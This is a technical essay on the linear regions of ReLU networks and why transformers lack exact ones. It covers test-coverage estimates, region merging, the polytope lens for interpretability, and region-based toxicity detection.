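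Statisticians call the total probability of everything unseen the missing mass. It depends on which tests were drawn, but it varies little from one set of tests to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound under which, with 10,000 tests, the chance that the missing mass is more than two percentage points below its average is less than 1 in 2,000.

All these results assume that the tests and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Good describes a random sample from one population, but a test set often isn't one. If a developer pads the tests with slightly altered copies of the same images, the copies may share regions, and the estimate will be too low. An attacker can choose inputs that fall outside the tested regions every time. A change of camera or hospital can also move inputs into untested regions, and the estimate won't reflect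 this because the formula uses only the old inputs. The operator can, however, keep counting regions while the network is in use.

### Borrowing tests from similar regions

If a new input's own region holds no test, perhaps the tests in similar regions can stand in for it. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, began with the error rate inside one region. By a standard inequality, if $N_i$ random examples fall in region $i$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true error rate there exceeds the observed one by at most

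$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N_i}}.$$

At 95% confidence, it takes 185 examples in one region to bring this limit down to 0.1. With one example, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. With no examples, it is infinite. Ji and colleagues observe that the vast majority of test inputs to deep networks produce patterns that no training input produced, so the limit is usually infinite.

To fix this, they average the errors over all regions, giving more weight to those whose patterns differ in fewer neurons. Results from He and colleagues suggest why this might work. Although nearly every image had its own pattern, images of the same class had similar ones. Classifying each image by the nearest known patterns gave the right class for more than 98% of MNIST images in all five convolutional networks.

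Ji and colleagues used only the last ReLU layer and rejected the images with the highest estimated error. The networks classified 70% to 73% of all CIFAR-100 images correctly, and 90% to 92% of the accepted images, averaged over different rejection cut-offs. A simpler measure, based on how uncertain the network's output was, did about as well. The error estimates help in deciding which answers to trust, but they don't prove anything about a region. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited data, the averaged error need not approach the true error in the region.

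### Merging regions with nearly equal maps

The averaging method compares patterns, but a property depends on the map. If two regions have nearly the same map, one could merge them and count a test in either as a test of both. Sudjianto and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2020 to simplify networks. They combined connected regions with similar coefficients and absorbed the smallest regions into larger neighbours. This produces a new, simpler model, so a proof about it may not hold for the original network.

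*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) gave some reason to expect many similar maps. It reports that nearby regions keep becoming more alike as a network grows past the size needed to fit all its training data. But merging also has to work for two test images, which are usually not in nearby regions.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tests this directly. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the matrices that two regions apply to the input to compute the last hidden layer. The study merges the regions if the same neurons of that layer are on in both and

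$$\frac{\|A - A'\|_F}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|A\|_F + \|A'\|_F\right)} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The left side is 0 for equal matrices and never more than 2. The useful tolerances were between 0.2 and 0.5, and a tolerance of 1 or more merged regions with little in common.

To judge the result, the study estimates how much an image's region reveals about which digit the image shows. Identifying the digit takes 3.319 bits. In a saturated network the estimate reaches this maximum whatever the network has learned, because a region that holds only one image identifies its digit. If merging finds real similarities, the estimate should drop below the maximum. With ten or more inputs and a tolerance of 0.5, it ended up 0.27 to 0.43 bits below for 15 neurons per layer, 0.03 to 0.07 bits below for 25, and at most 0.004 bits below for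 50. The study concludes that merging helps at widths 7 to 15 and fails at width 50, where nearly every region has a clearly different matrix.

This is discouraging for carrying test results to new inputs. Merging did least for the networks in which almost every image was alone in its region, and those networks are much smaller than any image classifier in practical use. Networks with seven neurons per layer hardly needed merging, since their occupancy was never above 0.125. Even where merging has an effect, it may not be enough. In the wide breast cancer network, a tolerance of 0.3 reduced the 103 regions to about 76 classes for 114 samples, so at least a third of the samples were still alone in their class.

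The merged classes also leave out the constant term. Each region's map has the form $Ax + c$, and the criterion compares only the matrices. Take a network whose last hidden layer is one neuron with the preactivation

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1) + \max(0, x - 2) + 1.$$

This is always positive, so the neuron is always on. Its output is $x + 1$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and $x$ for $x$ above 2. The slope is 1 in both regions, so the criterion merges them at any tolerance. But the requirement that the output be at most 2 holds everywhere in the first region and nowhere in the second. The study notes that classifiers have the same problem, because the network can give different answers in two merged regions even if their matrices are exactly equal.

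Leaving out the constant suits the study's goal of measuring information, but a proof must include it. Adding it to the criterion would merge fewer regions, but the classes would still be approximate, because at a tolerance of 0.3 two matrices can differ by 30% of their average size. The classes also depend on the order in which the program visits the regions, because regions 1 and 3 can each be close enough to region 2 without being close enough to each other. In the study's checks at this tolerance, changing the order altered the number of classes by up to 9.4% of the number of regions.

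One could repair the argument with a safety margin. If the tested region's map is $Ax + c$ and the new one's is $A'x + c'$, the two outputs at $x$ differ by at most

$$\|A' - A\|_F\,\|x\| + \|c' - c\|,$$

where $\|x\|$ and $\|c' - c\|$ are ordinary lengths. A property that holds for the first map with more than this to spare also holds for the second. But to compute the margin one has to know the new region's map, and anyone who knows that map can check the property on the new region directly, without the earlier test.

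## 2022 to 2026: regions as a unit of interpretation

Regions can also help people understand what a network has learned. If two inputs go through the same affine map, an explanation of how the network treats one should apply to the other. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, propose that groups of neighbouring regions share a meaning. If they are right, what a tester learns from one input would also apply to inputs in nearby regions, so it would matter less that nearly every image has a region to itself.

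### One explanation for each region

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses the affine map as the explanation. Its method, OpenBox, records an input's activation pattern and computes the map for that input's region. The map's weights show which pixels raise or lower the score for each class. The weights in the region's inequalities show why the input is in that region rather than a neighbouring one.

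Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that alters an input in many ways and fits a linear model to the network's responses. They tested two networks with ten hidden neurons each, one that told ankle boots from bags and one that told coats from pullovers. For each of 600 test images per task, they compared the weights that explain the image with the weights that explain its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave the two images identical weights in about half the cases, and LIME's explanations were much less consistent. LIME's linear models also gave some probabilities below 0 or above 1, whereas OpenBox always reproduces the network's output exactly.

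The figure of one half depends on how small the networks were. The images produced only 78 of the 1,024 possible activation patterns in one network and 23 in the other. In an image classifier of ordinary width, two neighbouring images would almost never share a region, so OpenBox would no longer guarantee them the same explanation.

A shared explanation can also cover too many inputs. Chu and colleagues trained a second version of each network with non-negative and mostly zero weights, which made the explanations easier to read. For coats and pullovers, test accuracy barely changed, at 86.7% compared with 86.8%. But a single region held 3,932 of the 4,000 training coats and 3,942 of the 4,000 training pullovers, so nearly all the images had the same explanation. That explanation still helped find the causes of errors. For example, the network misclassified one coat as a pullover because the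 mosaic pattern on its cloth matched the pullover weights better.

### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) looked for the right basic unit for explaining a network. Single neurons are a poor choice because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

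Many researchers therefore interpret directions, which are fixed mixtures of neurons. The length of the activation vector along a direction indicates how strongly some feature is present. But a layer with 500 neurons can have only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than 500 features, some of their directions overlap and the features interfere with one another.

ReLUs can suppress this interference. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that turns on only when both are active will respond to car wheels but not to the other features.

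However, such thresholds make the meaning of a direction depend on the length of the vector. When Black and colleagues multiplied the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar by a large enough factor, the classifier classified the picture as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations was the same. A direction therefore has a meaning only within certain limits, and they proposed that polytopes set these limits. Their polytopes divide a hidden layer's activation space, not the input space, according to which neurons in that layer and later ones are on.

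The proposed unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. Two polytopes that share a border usually differ in the state of one neuron, so Black and colleagues expect their maps to be similar unless some weights are unusually large.

This condition is important. When one neuron switches on at a border, the matrix $T$ changes by exactly

$$u\,g^\top,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the neuron's preactivation and $u$ is the effect of its output on the network's outputs. In the exclusive-or network, crossing the line $x + y = 0$ turns on a neuron with $g = (1, 1)$ and $u = -3$. The coefficients of the map change from $(2, 2)$ to $(-1, -1)$, so the slope reverses between two neighbouring regions. Neighbours have similar maps only if $u\,g^\top$ is small compared with $T$.

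### Clusters with one meaning

Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning. To find such groups, they recorded hidden activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, clustered them, and looked at the images or text in each cluster. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as one kind of animal, an emotional state or strings of DNA letters.

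Clustering by activation pattern also worked, even though a pattern records only which neurons are on. In GPT-2, one cluster grouped "http" with "https". Others contained spans of time, decimal points in numbers, or terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers labeled the clusters by eye, and some labels are doubtful, such as "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

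These clusters are weak evidence for preferring polytopes to directions. Black and colleagues looked for directions in one layer of GPT-2 small, using a standard method that writes each activation vector as a sum of non-negative parts. Most of the directions they found also had a single meaning, and they concluded that some features keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. In addition, they clustered whole activation vectors, which we would expect to be similar for inputs with similar meanings under either view. A stronger test would take one direction with several meanings, record only each input's position along it, and check whether the meanings separate.

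GPT-2 does not have exact polytopes either, because its activation function, GELU, is smooth. For such functions, Black and colleagues use "soft" polytopes, an idea from earlier work by Balestriero and Baraniuk. The similar function Swish, in its simplest form, computes

$$z \cdot \sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

$\sigma(z)$ can be read as the probability that the neuron is on. The output is then an average of the "on" value $z$ and the "off" value 0, weighted by that probability. For $z = 2$, the probability is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. For a whole network, the map at an input becomes a weighted average of the maps of all the regions. The weights depend on the input, so two inputs with the same pattern of signs no longer have exactly the same map. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, call defining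 regions with soft borders an open problem and suggest replacing the smooth function with a piecewise linear approximation.

### Where the boundaries lie

Black and colleagues also predicted that polytope boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons whose states differed and divided that count by the distance between the two activation vectors. This density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes in the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy.

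The difference was small but statistically significant ($p < 10^{-45}$). It was larger in layers closer to the output, where the activations carry more information about the class. The measure misses neurons that switch on and off again between the two images. When Black and colleagues instead estimated the density at points along paths between images, they saw the same tendency but described it as relatively weak.

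Humayun and colleagues likewise found that region borders gather around the decision boundary late in training. But Zhang and Wu found that networks with similar accuracy can have very different regions if they are trained differently. For example, Huchette and colleagues report in their survey that dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, puts more regions around decision boundaries. A high density of region borders between two classes may therefore partly reflect the training method.

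Black and colleagues also expected polytopes to mark where a direction stops being valid, so a classifier's answer should tend to change where a scaled activation vector crosses many polytope boundaries. As they scaled a vector down towards zero, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway. The same peak appeared for random directions, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of a direction's validity.

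Class changes at large scales should be expected, because a decision boundary can pass through a region. In the exclusive-or network, $(0.2, 0.2)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the same affine map but different classes, and the second input is 5 times the first. Black and colleagues expected directions to keep their meaning under scaling within a polytope, but they may not if the affine map has a constant term, because scaling changes the linear part of the output and not the constant.

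### Objections and replies

Black and colleagues also posted their work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 23 September 2022. One commenter pointed out that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its space into polytopes. The existence of polytopes is therefore not evidence that they are useful for interpretation.

The comparisons with untrained networks partly address this. They show that trained networks, unlike random ones, have boundaries in places related to the classes. But the positions of these boundaries could still be a by-product of something that directions explain better.

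The same commenter was replying to Sharkey, who had written that polytopes matter only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain, and that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere. The commenter objected that this misdescribes how researchers use directions. Without assuming that the network is linear, researchers can interpret the directions after each nonlinearity and then study how the network turns one set of meaningful directions into the next, with the nonlinearity as part of that mechanism. Sharkey seems right that an explanation has to cover the nonlinearity, but that doesn't show that polytopes are the best way to do so.

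The exchange had begun with the commenter's objection about layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activation vector to a roughly fixed length before a layer uses it. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it into another polytope. The amount of rescaling depends on all the features present at once, so it would be hard for the network to control. The commenter suggested that training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable but noted that both can be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes are unbounded cones, and rescaling a vector leaves it in the same cone.

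Some language models have layers like this. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) studies Llama 2 and Mistral, whose feedforward layers have no biases. Each border has the form $w \cdot x = 0$, so multiplying $x$ by a positive number keeps it on the same side. Normalisation therefore cannot move a vector into another region of such a layer, which removes the objection for these models, at least for one layer at a time. But if the regions are cones, they cannot limit a vector's length, and limiting it was one of the main reasons for using polytopes.

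Perhaps the hardest problem is breaking an explanation into parts. Someone who has a direction for "sunny day" can add it to the activations for a picture of a duck and expect the result to represent a duck on a sunny day. A commenter asked what the equivalent operation would be for polytopes, and suggested switching some neurons to the states they usually have in sunny pictures.

The authors replied that this was one of the major open questions. Clustering assigns each input to one group, but a picture can contain many features at once. They hoped to find directions in the space of activation patterns, but expected these to interact, so simply adding them would not always work. In the paper, they write that they are "not sure" whether the gains are worth the drawbacks.

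Sharkey's later work uses a different unit. In the 2025 podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (AXRP), he describes an attempt to break up a network's parameters instead of its activations. In the October 2026 study of occupancy, merging similar regions failed in the widest networks, which is a reason to doubt that regions form large natural groups. But that study tested small networks that classify digits, so its result may not hold for the hidden layers of large models.

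### Boundaries that hardly change the function

The polytope lens uses the number of boundaries between two points as a sign of how differently the network treats them. But some boundaries hardly change the map. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* compares the number of regions along a path with a direct measure of nonlinearity. The measure, called absolute deviation, is the area between the network's output along each segment of the path and the straight line that joins the outputs at its two ends:

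$$\int_0^1 |f(x(t)) - a(t)|\,\|x_1 - x_0\|\,dt.$$

Here $x(t)$ moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and $a(t)$ is the straight line.

The earlier function $b$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 2. The straight line between the endpoints is 0 throughout, so the absolute deviation is the area of the triangle, which is 1. Multiplying $b$ by 0.01 keeps the same two regions on this interval but reduces the deviation to 0.01.

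The experiments tested a VGG and a ResNet image classifier along 1,024 closed paths, each passing through eight slightly shifted versions of a training image. In every setting, the rank correlation between the number of regions and the absolute deviation was between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 would mean that the two always rank the paths in the same order. The number of regions a path crossed therefore predicted very little about how nonlinear the network was along it.

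A network needs a more irregular function to fit random labels than to fit correct ones. When some or all of the labels were random, both networks had a higher deviation on almost every path than when they were trained on correct labels. The ResNet usually had more regions too, but the VGG network had fewer on nearly every path.

Another experiment trained ResNets of increasing width on data in which 20% of the labels were random. The number of regions kept growing with width, but the deviation rose only until the network was just wide enough to fit all the labels, then fell, along with the error on test images. So a wider network can have more regions and still compute a smoother function.

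These results weaken the case for treating polytope boundaries as boundaries of meaning, because every boundary counts equally, even if the map barely changes across it. One could weight each boundary by the size of the change in the map, $u\,g^\top$. The study leaves for future work a count that gives redundant regions less weight.

An alternative is to group the affine maps directly, ignoring the region boundaries. Sattelberg and colleagues did this for several networks trained on MNIST. For each of the ten digit scores, they computed the affine map at every training image and sorted these maps into $k$ clusters. To classify a test image, they computed its ten maps, replaced each with the centre of the nearest cluster, and chose the digit with the highest resulting score.

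Inception-v3, a large image classifier, did little better than chance with one cluster per score. With ten clusters per score, it was more accurate than an unmodified network with one layer of 128 neurons, which classified 96% of test images correctly. Two smaller convolutional networks needed 10,000 clusters to reach that level, and ResNet-152, another large classifier, was inaccurate at every number of clusters tested.

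Sattelberg and colleagues' result suggests that many of the maps in Inception-v3 are similar, but the failure with ResNet-152 means we can't assume this of other networks. Their conclusion that about ten regions can approximate Inception-v3 reasonably well on this task goes too far, because the method chooses a cluster separately for each of the ten scores. With ten clusters per score, there are up to $10^{10}$ combinations, and the choice among them can itself carry information about the digit. Making that choice also requires running the original network and computing the image's own maps.

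### Detecting toxic text

Region features can be useful even when no two inputs share a region. Balestriero and colleagues used them to detect toxic text with language models that they had not trained for this purpose. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its feedforward layers process a vector for each one. In every layer, the researchers computed seven numbers:

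- the mean, minimum, maximum and spread, across tokens, of the balance between units that are on and units that are off;
- the minimum, mean and spread of the distance from a token's vector to the nearest region border.

This gives 224 numbers per text for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. Balestriero and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on these numbers. They report that it ranked a random toxic text above a random harmless one 99.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the best of six existing toxicity detectors. With only the first three layers and a different classifier, the figure was still about 95%, and the calculation took 0.005 seconds per text instead of 0.061. Mistral 7B gave similar results, although it lacked Llama 2's safety training.

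The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Its classifier was trained on the same dataset the test examples came from, while the others were ready-made. Many of the toxic examples were also ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place. A classifier could learn to detect out-of-place sentences, toxic or not, and a test with harmless inserted sentences would have ruled this out.

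That can't explain the result on a separate set of Wikipedia comments, which had no inserted sentences. The method scored 99.9% on these, though with a more flexible classifier, while the best entry in a public competition scored 98.9%. With a linear classifier and labels for only 10% of the training comments, the method averaged 86%.

The regions of a language model therefore carry information about meaning. But summarizing each layer with seven averages and extremes discards almost everything about which region each token is in, and Balestriero and colleagues think such features suit only coarse distinctions. They also treat the models' smooth activation functions as ReLUs with soft region membership, so the features describe approximate regions. Two texts with the same 224 numbers can go through different computations, and a correct answer on one does not guarantee a correct answer on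 the other.

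## Why transformers have no exact linear regions

Llama 2 and Mistral, the language models in the toxicity experiments, are transformers, like nearly all language models in use. In a ReLU network, fixing the on/off states leaves only affine steps. A transformer also contains exponentials, divisions and products of two numbers that both depend on the input, and these remain even if every on/off state is fixed.

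### The steps that are not affine

A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a fixed table. GLM-5, for example, has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens and embeddings of 6,144 numbers each (*GLM-5*, 2026). Every later step is arithmetic on vectors, so we can ask whether the output is an affine function of the embeddings on some part of embedding space.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, and this addition is affine.

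An attention block consists of several heads. A head multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes a score for each pair of tokens,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The output for token $i$ is an average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores:

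$$o_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}\,v_j.$$

In a language model, the sums run over token $i$ and the tokens before it. The score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so doubling all the embeddings quadruples it. Softmax then takes exponentials and divides by their sum. The resulting weights multiply the values, which also depend on the input. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a variant with an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which lets a head's weights add up to less than 1 but doesn't make the output any closer to affine.

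Some recent models use "linear attention" in most layers. Qwen3.5 has three such layers for every layer with full softmax attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The word "linear" refers to the amount of computation, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. In its simplest form, linear attention drops the softmax and outputs $\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\,v_j$. Doubling all the embeddings multiplies this output by eight, whereas a linear function's output would only double.

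Before each block, the model rescales the vectors. The usual method is RMSNorm, which divides a vector of $d$ entries by their root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Here $g$ is a list of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive constant that prevents division by zero. If we leave out $g$ and $\varepsilon$, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ become $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$. Their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, but a linear function would give the average of the two outputs, $(0.71, 0.71)$. Batch normalisation doesn't have this problem, because after training it divides by a fixed number instead of one computed from the input.

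The feed-forward block in GPT-2 is an ordinary network with one hidden layer and the smooth activation function GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Many newer models use SiLU instead, as *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) notes. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives its formula as

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

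which is the simplest form of Swish. These models also tend to have a gate, meaning that the block computes two lists of numbers from the same vector and multiplies them. The version with SiLU, called SwiGLU, has this form in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026):

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big].$$

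Replacing SiLU with a ReLU would not make the block piecewise linear, because the block would still multiply the gate by another function of the input. If both matrices leave a single number $x$ unchanged, the block would compute $x^2$ for positive $x$.

### One attention head

Consider a head with a fixed query of 1 that reads two tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and $t$. Let each token's key and value equal its embedding. The scores are then 0 and $t$, the values are also 0 and $t$, and the output is

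$$\frac{e^0 \cdot 0 + e^t \cdot t}{e^0 + e^t} = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

This is exactly the SiLU curve, produced by attention alone. The output is 0 at $t = 0$ and 1.762 at $t = 2$. If the head were affine between these points, the output at $t = 1$ would be the average of the two outputs, 0.881, but it is 0.731.

The curve is not straight on any interval, however short, because its second derivative is positive for $t$ between about −2.4 and 2.4 and negative outside that range. Far from zero it is very nearly straight; at $t = 10$, for example, the output is 9.9995. Multiplying the scores by larger factors brings the whole curve closer to $\max(0, t)$, which has linear regions, but no finite factor makes the two equal.

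The query is fixed in this example, which leaves out another source of curvature. If the second token also supplied the query, its score would be $t^2$.

### Why there is no region anywhere

Even if one head is curved, the whole model could in principle be linear on some small set, because the curvature of different parts could cancel there. To rule this out, we use real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic. So are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, and quotients of them whose denominator is never zero. The ReLU is not real-analytic, because it has a kink at zero.

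The denominator of a softmax is always positive, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator of RMSNorm above zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses facts like these to prove that a transformer with an analytic activation function, such as GELU, is jointly real-analytic in its weights and input embeddings.

Now suppose that such a model $f$ equals an affine map $Ax + b$ on some open set, however small. The difference

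$$g(x) = f(x) - Ax - b$$

is real-analytic and zero on that set. Pick a point $p$ in the set and any other point $q$, and move along the segment from $p$ to $q$. If $g$ stopped being zero along the way, there would be a last point up to which it was zero. By continuity, all derivatives of $g$ along the segment would be zero at that point too. Every coefficient of the power series there would then be zero, so $g$ would stay zero a little further on, which is a contradiction. So $g$ is zero at $q$ as well, and $f$ is the same affine map everywhere.

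A transformer made only of analytic parts therefore has either one linear region that covers the whole space or none with any volume. If the output at the midpoint of even one pair of embeddings differs from the average of the outputs at those two embeddings, the model has no linear region with any volume. In a ReLU network, the same result would show only that the two inputs lie in different activation regions.

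For most language models even this test is unnecessary. RMSNorm limits the length of a vector for every input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) relies on this limit, and calculates that a normalised vector of 512 entries has a length of at most about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. Language models normally apply RMSNorm a final time before a matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits over the whole embedding space. An affine function can do that only if it is constant, so a model with a linear region would have to ignore its prompt.

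Smoothness alone is not enough for this argument. The function that is 0 for $x \le 0$ and $e^{-1/x}$ for $x > 0$ has derivatives of every order, yet it is constant on half the line. It is not analytic at zero, because all its derivatives there are zero but the function is positive for every $x > 0$.

An affine map can still agree with the model at isolated points or along a curve. For example, the line $0.881t$ agrees with the attention head only at $t = 0$ and $t = 2$. Such agreement is useless for extending a test result, because it gives no information about any third input.

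Su and Liu (2026) explain in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that the standard methods for counting regions do not apply to softmax because it is smooth. They instead count open connected regions in a limiting version of attention.

A ReLU network can also map two inputs to the same number, as the first tent map does with 0.3 and 0.7. Transformers essentially never do this with complete prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are random and training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at their last token. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six language models.

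The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it can fail when numbers are rounded coarsely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model that stores many of its attention entries as four-bit numbers, so two slightly different entries can become equal. This can give two prompts the same stored value, but it doesn't make the rest of the computation the same.

### The same branch without the same map

Many current models also make hard choices, which analytic functions cannot represent. The most common is in mixture-of-experts models, which divide the feed-forward block into many small networks, called experts, and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. Some models use a fast scoring step to select which earlier parts of the text a token attends to.

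The table lists the main curved steps and hard choices in several models whose weights anyone can download. It draws on *DeepSeek-V4*, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model card *Kimi K3*, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The two Nemotron models include Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing all pairs of tokens.

| Model | Curved steps | Hard choices |
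|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Softmax, RMSNorm, SwiGLU | 6 of 384 experts; up to 1,024 attention entries in some layers; limits inside SwiGLU |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Attention, RMSNorm | Experts; up to 512 attention entries in most layers |
| Kimi K3 | Linear attention in 69 layers, softmax attention in 24, SiTU-GLU | 16 of 896 experts |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba and attention layers, RMSNorm, squared ReLU | Experts; squared ReLU on or off |
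| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba and attention layers | 22 of 512 experts |

Kimi K3's activation function, SiTU-GLU, has a gate, like SwiGLU. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, adds a discrete selection step to its predecessor's design. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that 24 of its 93 layers now attend to at most 2,048 selected token positions instead of the whole text.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) treats models that are not fully analytic as piecewise analytic. He et al. similarly observed that when a network combines ReLUs with smooth activation functions, the ReLUs still divide the input space into pieces, but the network is smooth rather than linear within each piece.

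Two inputs share a branch if the model makes the same hard choices for both, at every token and in every layer. They share a map if one affine function applies to both and to a neighbourhood of each. Sharing a branch implies sharing a map in a ReLU network, but not in a transformer. A single squared ReLU neuron in Nemotron 3 Nano is enough to show this. It computes $z^2$ whenever it is on, so it outputs 1 at $z = 1$ and 9 at $z = 3$, but 4 at $z = 2$, where an affine map would give 5.

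Hard choices also don't give exact linear regions to a whole model that ends with RMSNorm. With every choice fixed as it is on one piece, the model becomes a single analytic formula that can be evaluated over the whole embedding space, even where the real model's choices would differ. If this formula were affine on a piece with volume, it would be affine everywhere. The final RMSNorm also keeps it bounded, so it would have to be constant. On every piece with volume, the model is therefore either non-affine or constant, and it can be constant only if the formula doesn't depend on the embeddings at all.

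The same argument applies to the limits inside SwiGLU. *DeepSeek-V4* describes capping the gate at 10 and clamping the number it multiplies to between −10 and 10. While the gate is at its cap, it is constant, so that unit is affine in the vector it receives. But that vector has already passed through RMSNorm and usually attention, so the unit is not affine in the embeddings.

Without a shared map, the rule that extends a convex property from tested inputs to their convex hull fails. Feed the output of the attention head above into a ReLU neuron that computes

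$$\max\Big(0,\; \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}} + 1\Big).$$

The head's output never falls below −0.28, so the neuron is on for every $t$ and all inputs share one branch. Suppose the neuron's output must be at least 0.9. It is 0.93 at $t = -4$ and 1 at $t = 0$, so both inputs pass. At the midpoint, $t = -2$, it is 0.76, which is too low.

Unlike the activation regions of a ReLU network, these pieces can also have gaps and curved borders. If the constant is 0.2 instead of 1, the neuron is off for $t$ between about −2.4 and −0.5 and on at either side. The inputs −4 and 0 then share a branch, but some of the inputs between them are on the other one. The borders are generally curved because the numbers that trigger a switch are curved functions of the embeddings.

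At some borders the output jumps. When two experts tie for the last place, a tiny change in the embeddings can replace one with the other, and the two may give quite different results. A proof about one choice of experts therefore cannot simply include the border, whereas a proof about a region of a ReLU network can.

In any case, two prompts probably rarely share a complete branch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses 6 of 384 experts for each token in each layer, and there are about 4.3 trillion ways to do so. A fixed rule based on the token's identity makes this choice in the first three layers, and a router makes it in the other 58, so two 100-token prompts share a branch only if all 5,800 router choices agree. The selection of attention entries is less of an obstacle for short texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, compresses every four tokens into one entry and keeps up to 512 entries, so it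 leaves none out until a text exceeds roughly 2,000 tokens.

### Prompts are isolated points

So far the embeddings could take any value, but in a real prompt each token's vector must come from the embedding table. In GLM-5, each position in a prompt holds one of 154,880 vectors with 6,144 dimensions, and the points between those vectors don't correspond to any text.

Even if transformers had linear regions, the regions would be of limited use because the midpoint between the embeddings of two prompts is normally not a prompt. A blend of two images of a seven, by contrast, is another image that someone could submit to the network. If all token vectors have the same length, for example, none of them is a weighted average of the others, and the same holds for prompts with the same number of tokens. The convex hull of a thousand tested prompts of this kind would then contain no untested prompt.

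Prompts of different lengths lie in different spaces. In GLM-5, a ten-token prompt is a point with 61,440 coordinates and an eleven-token prompt is a point with 67,584, so the model is a separate function for each length. A ball around a ten-token prompt, however large, contains no eleven-token prompt, so it can't contain the same request with "please" added. Padding short prompts with blank tokens would make the lengths equal, but inserting a word at the start would still shift every later token to a new position, which can move the prompt a large distance in the padded space.

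Verifiers can still use bounds instead of exact regions to try to prove that a property holds for all embeddings within some distance $r$ of a tested prompt's embeddings. If no other token's vector lies within $r$ of the original at any position, the tested prompt is the only one the proof covers, so for text the proof establishes nothing that running the model once would not.

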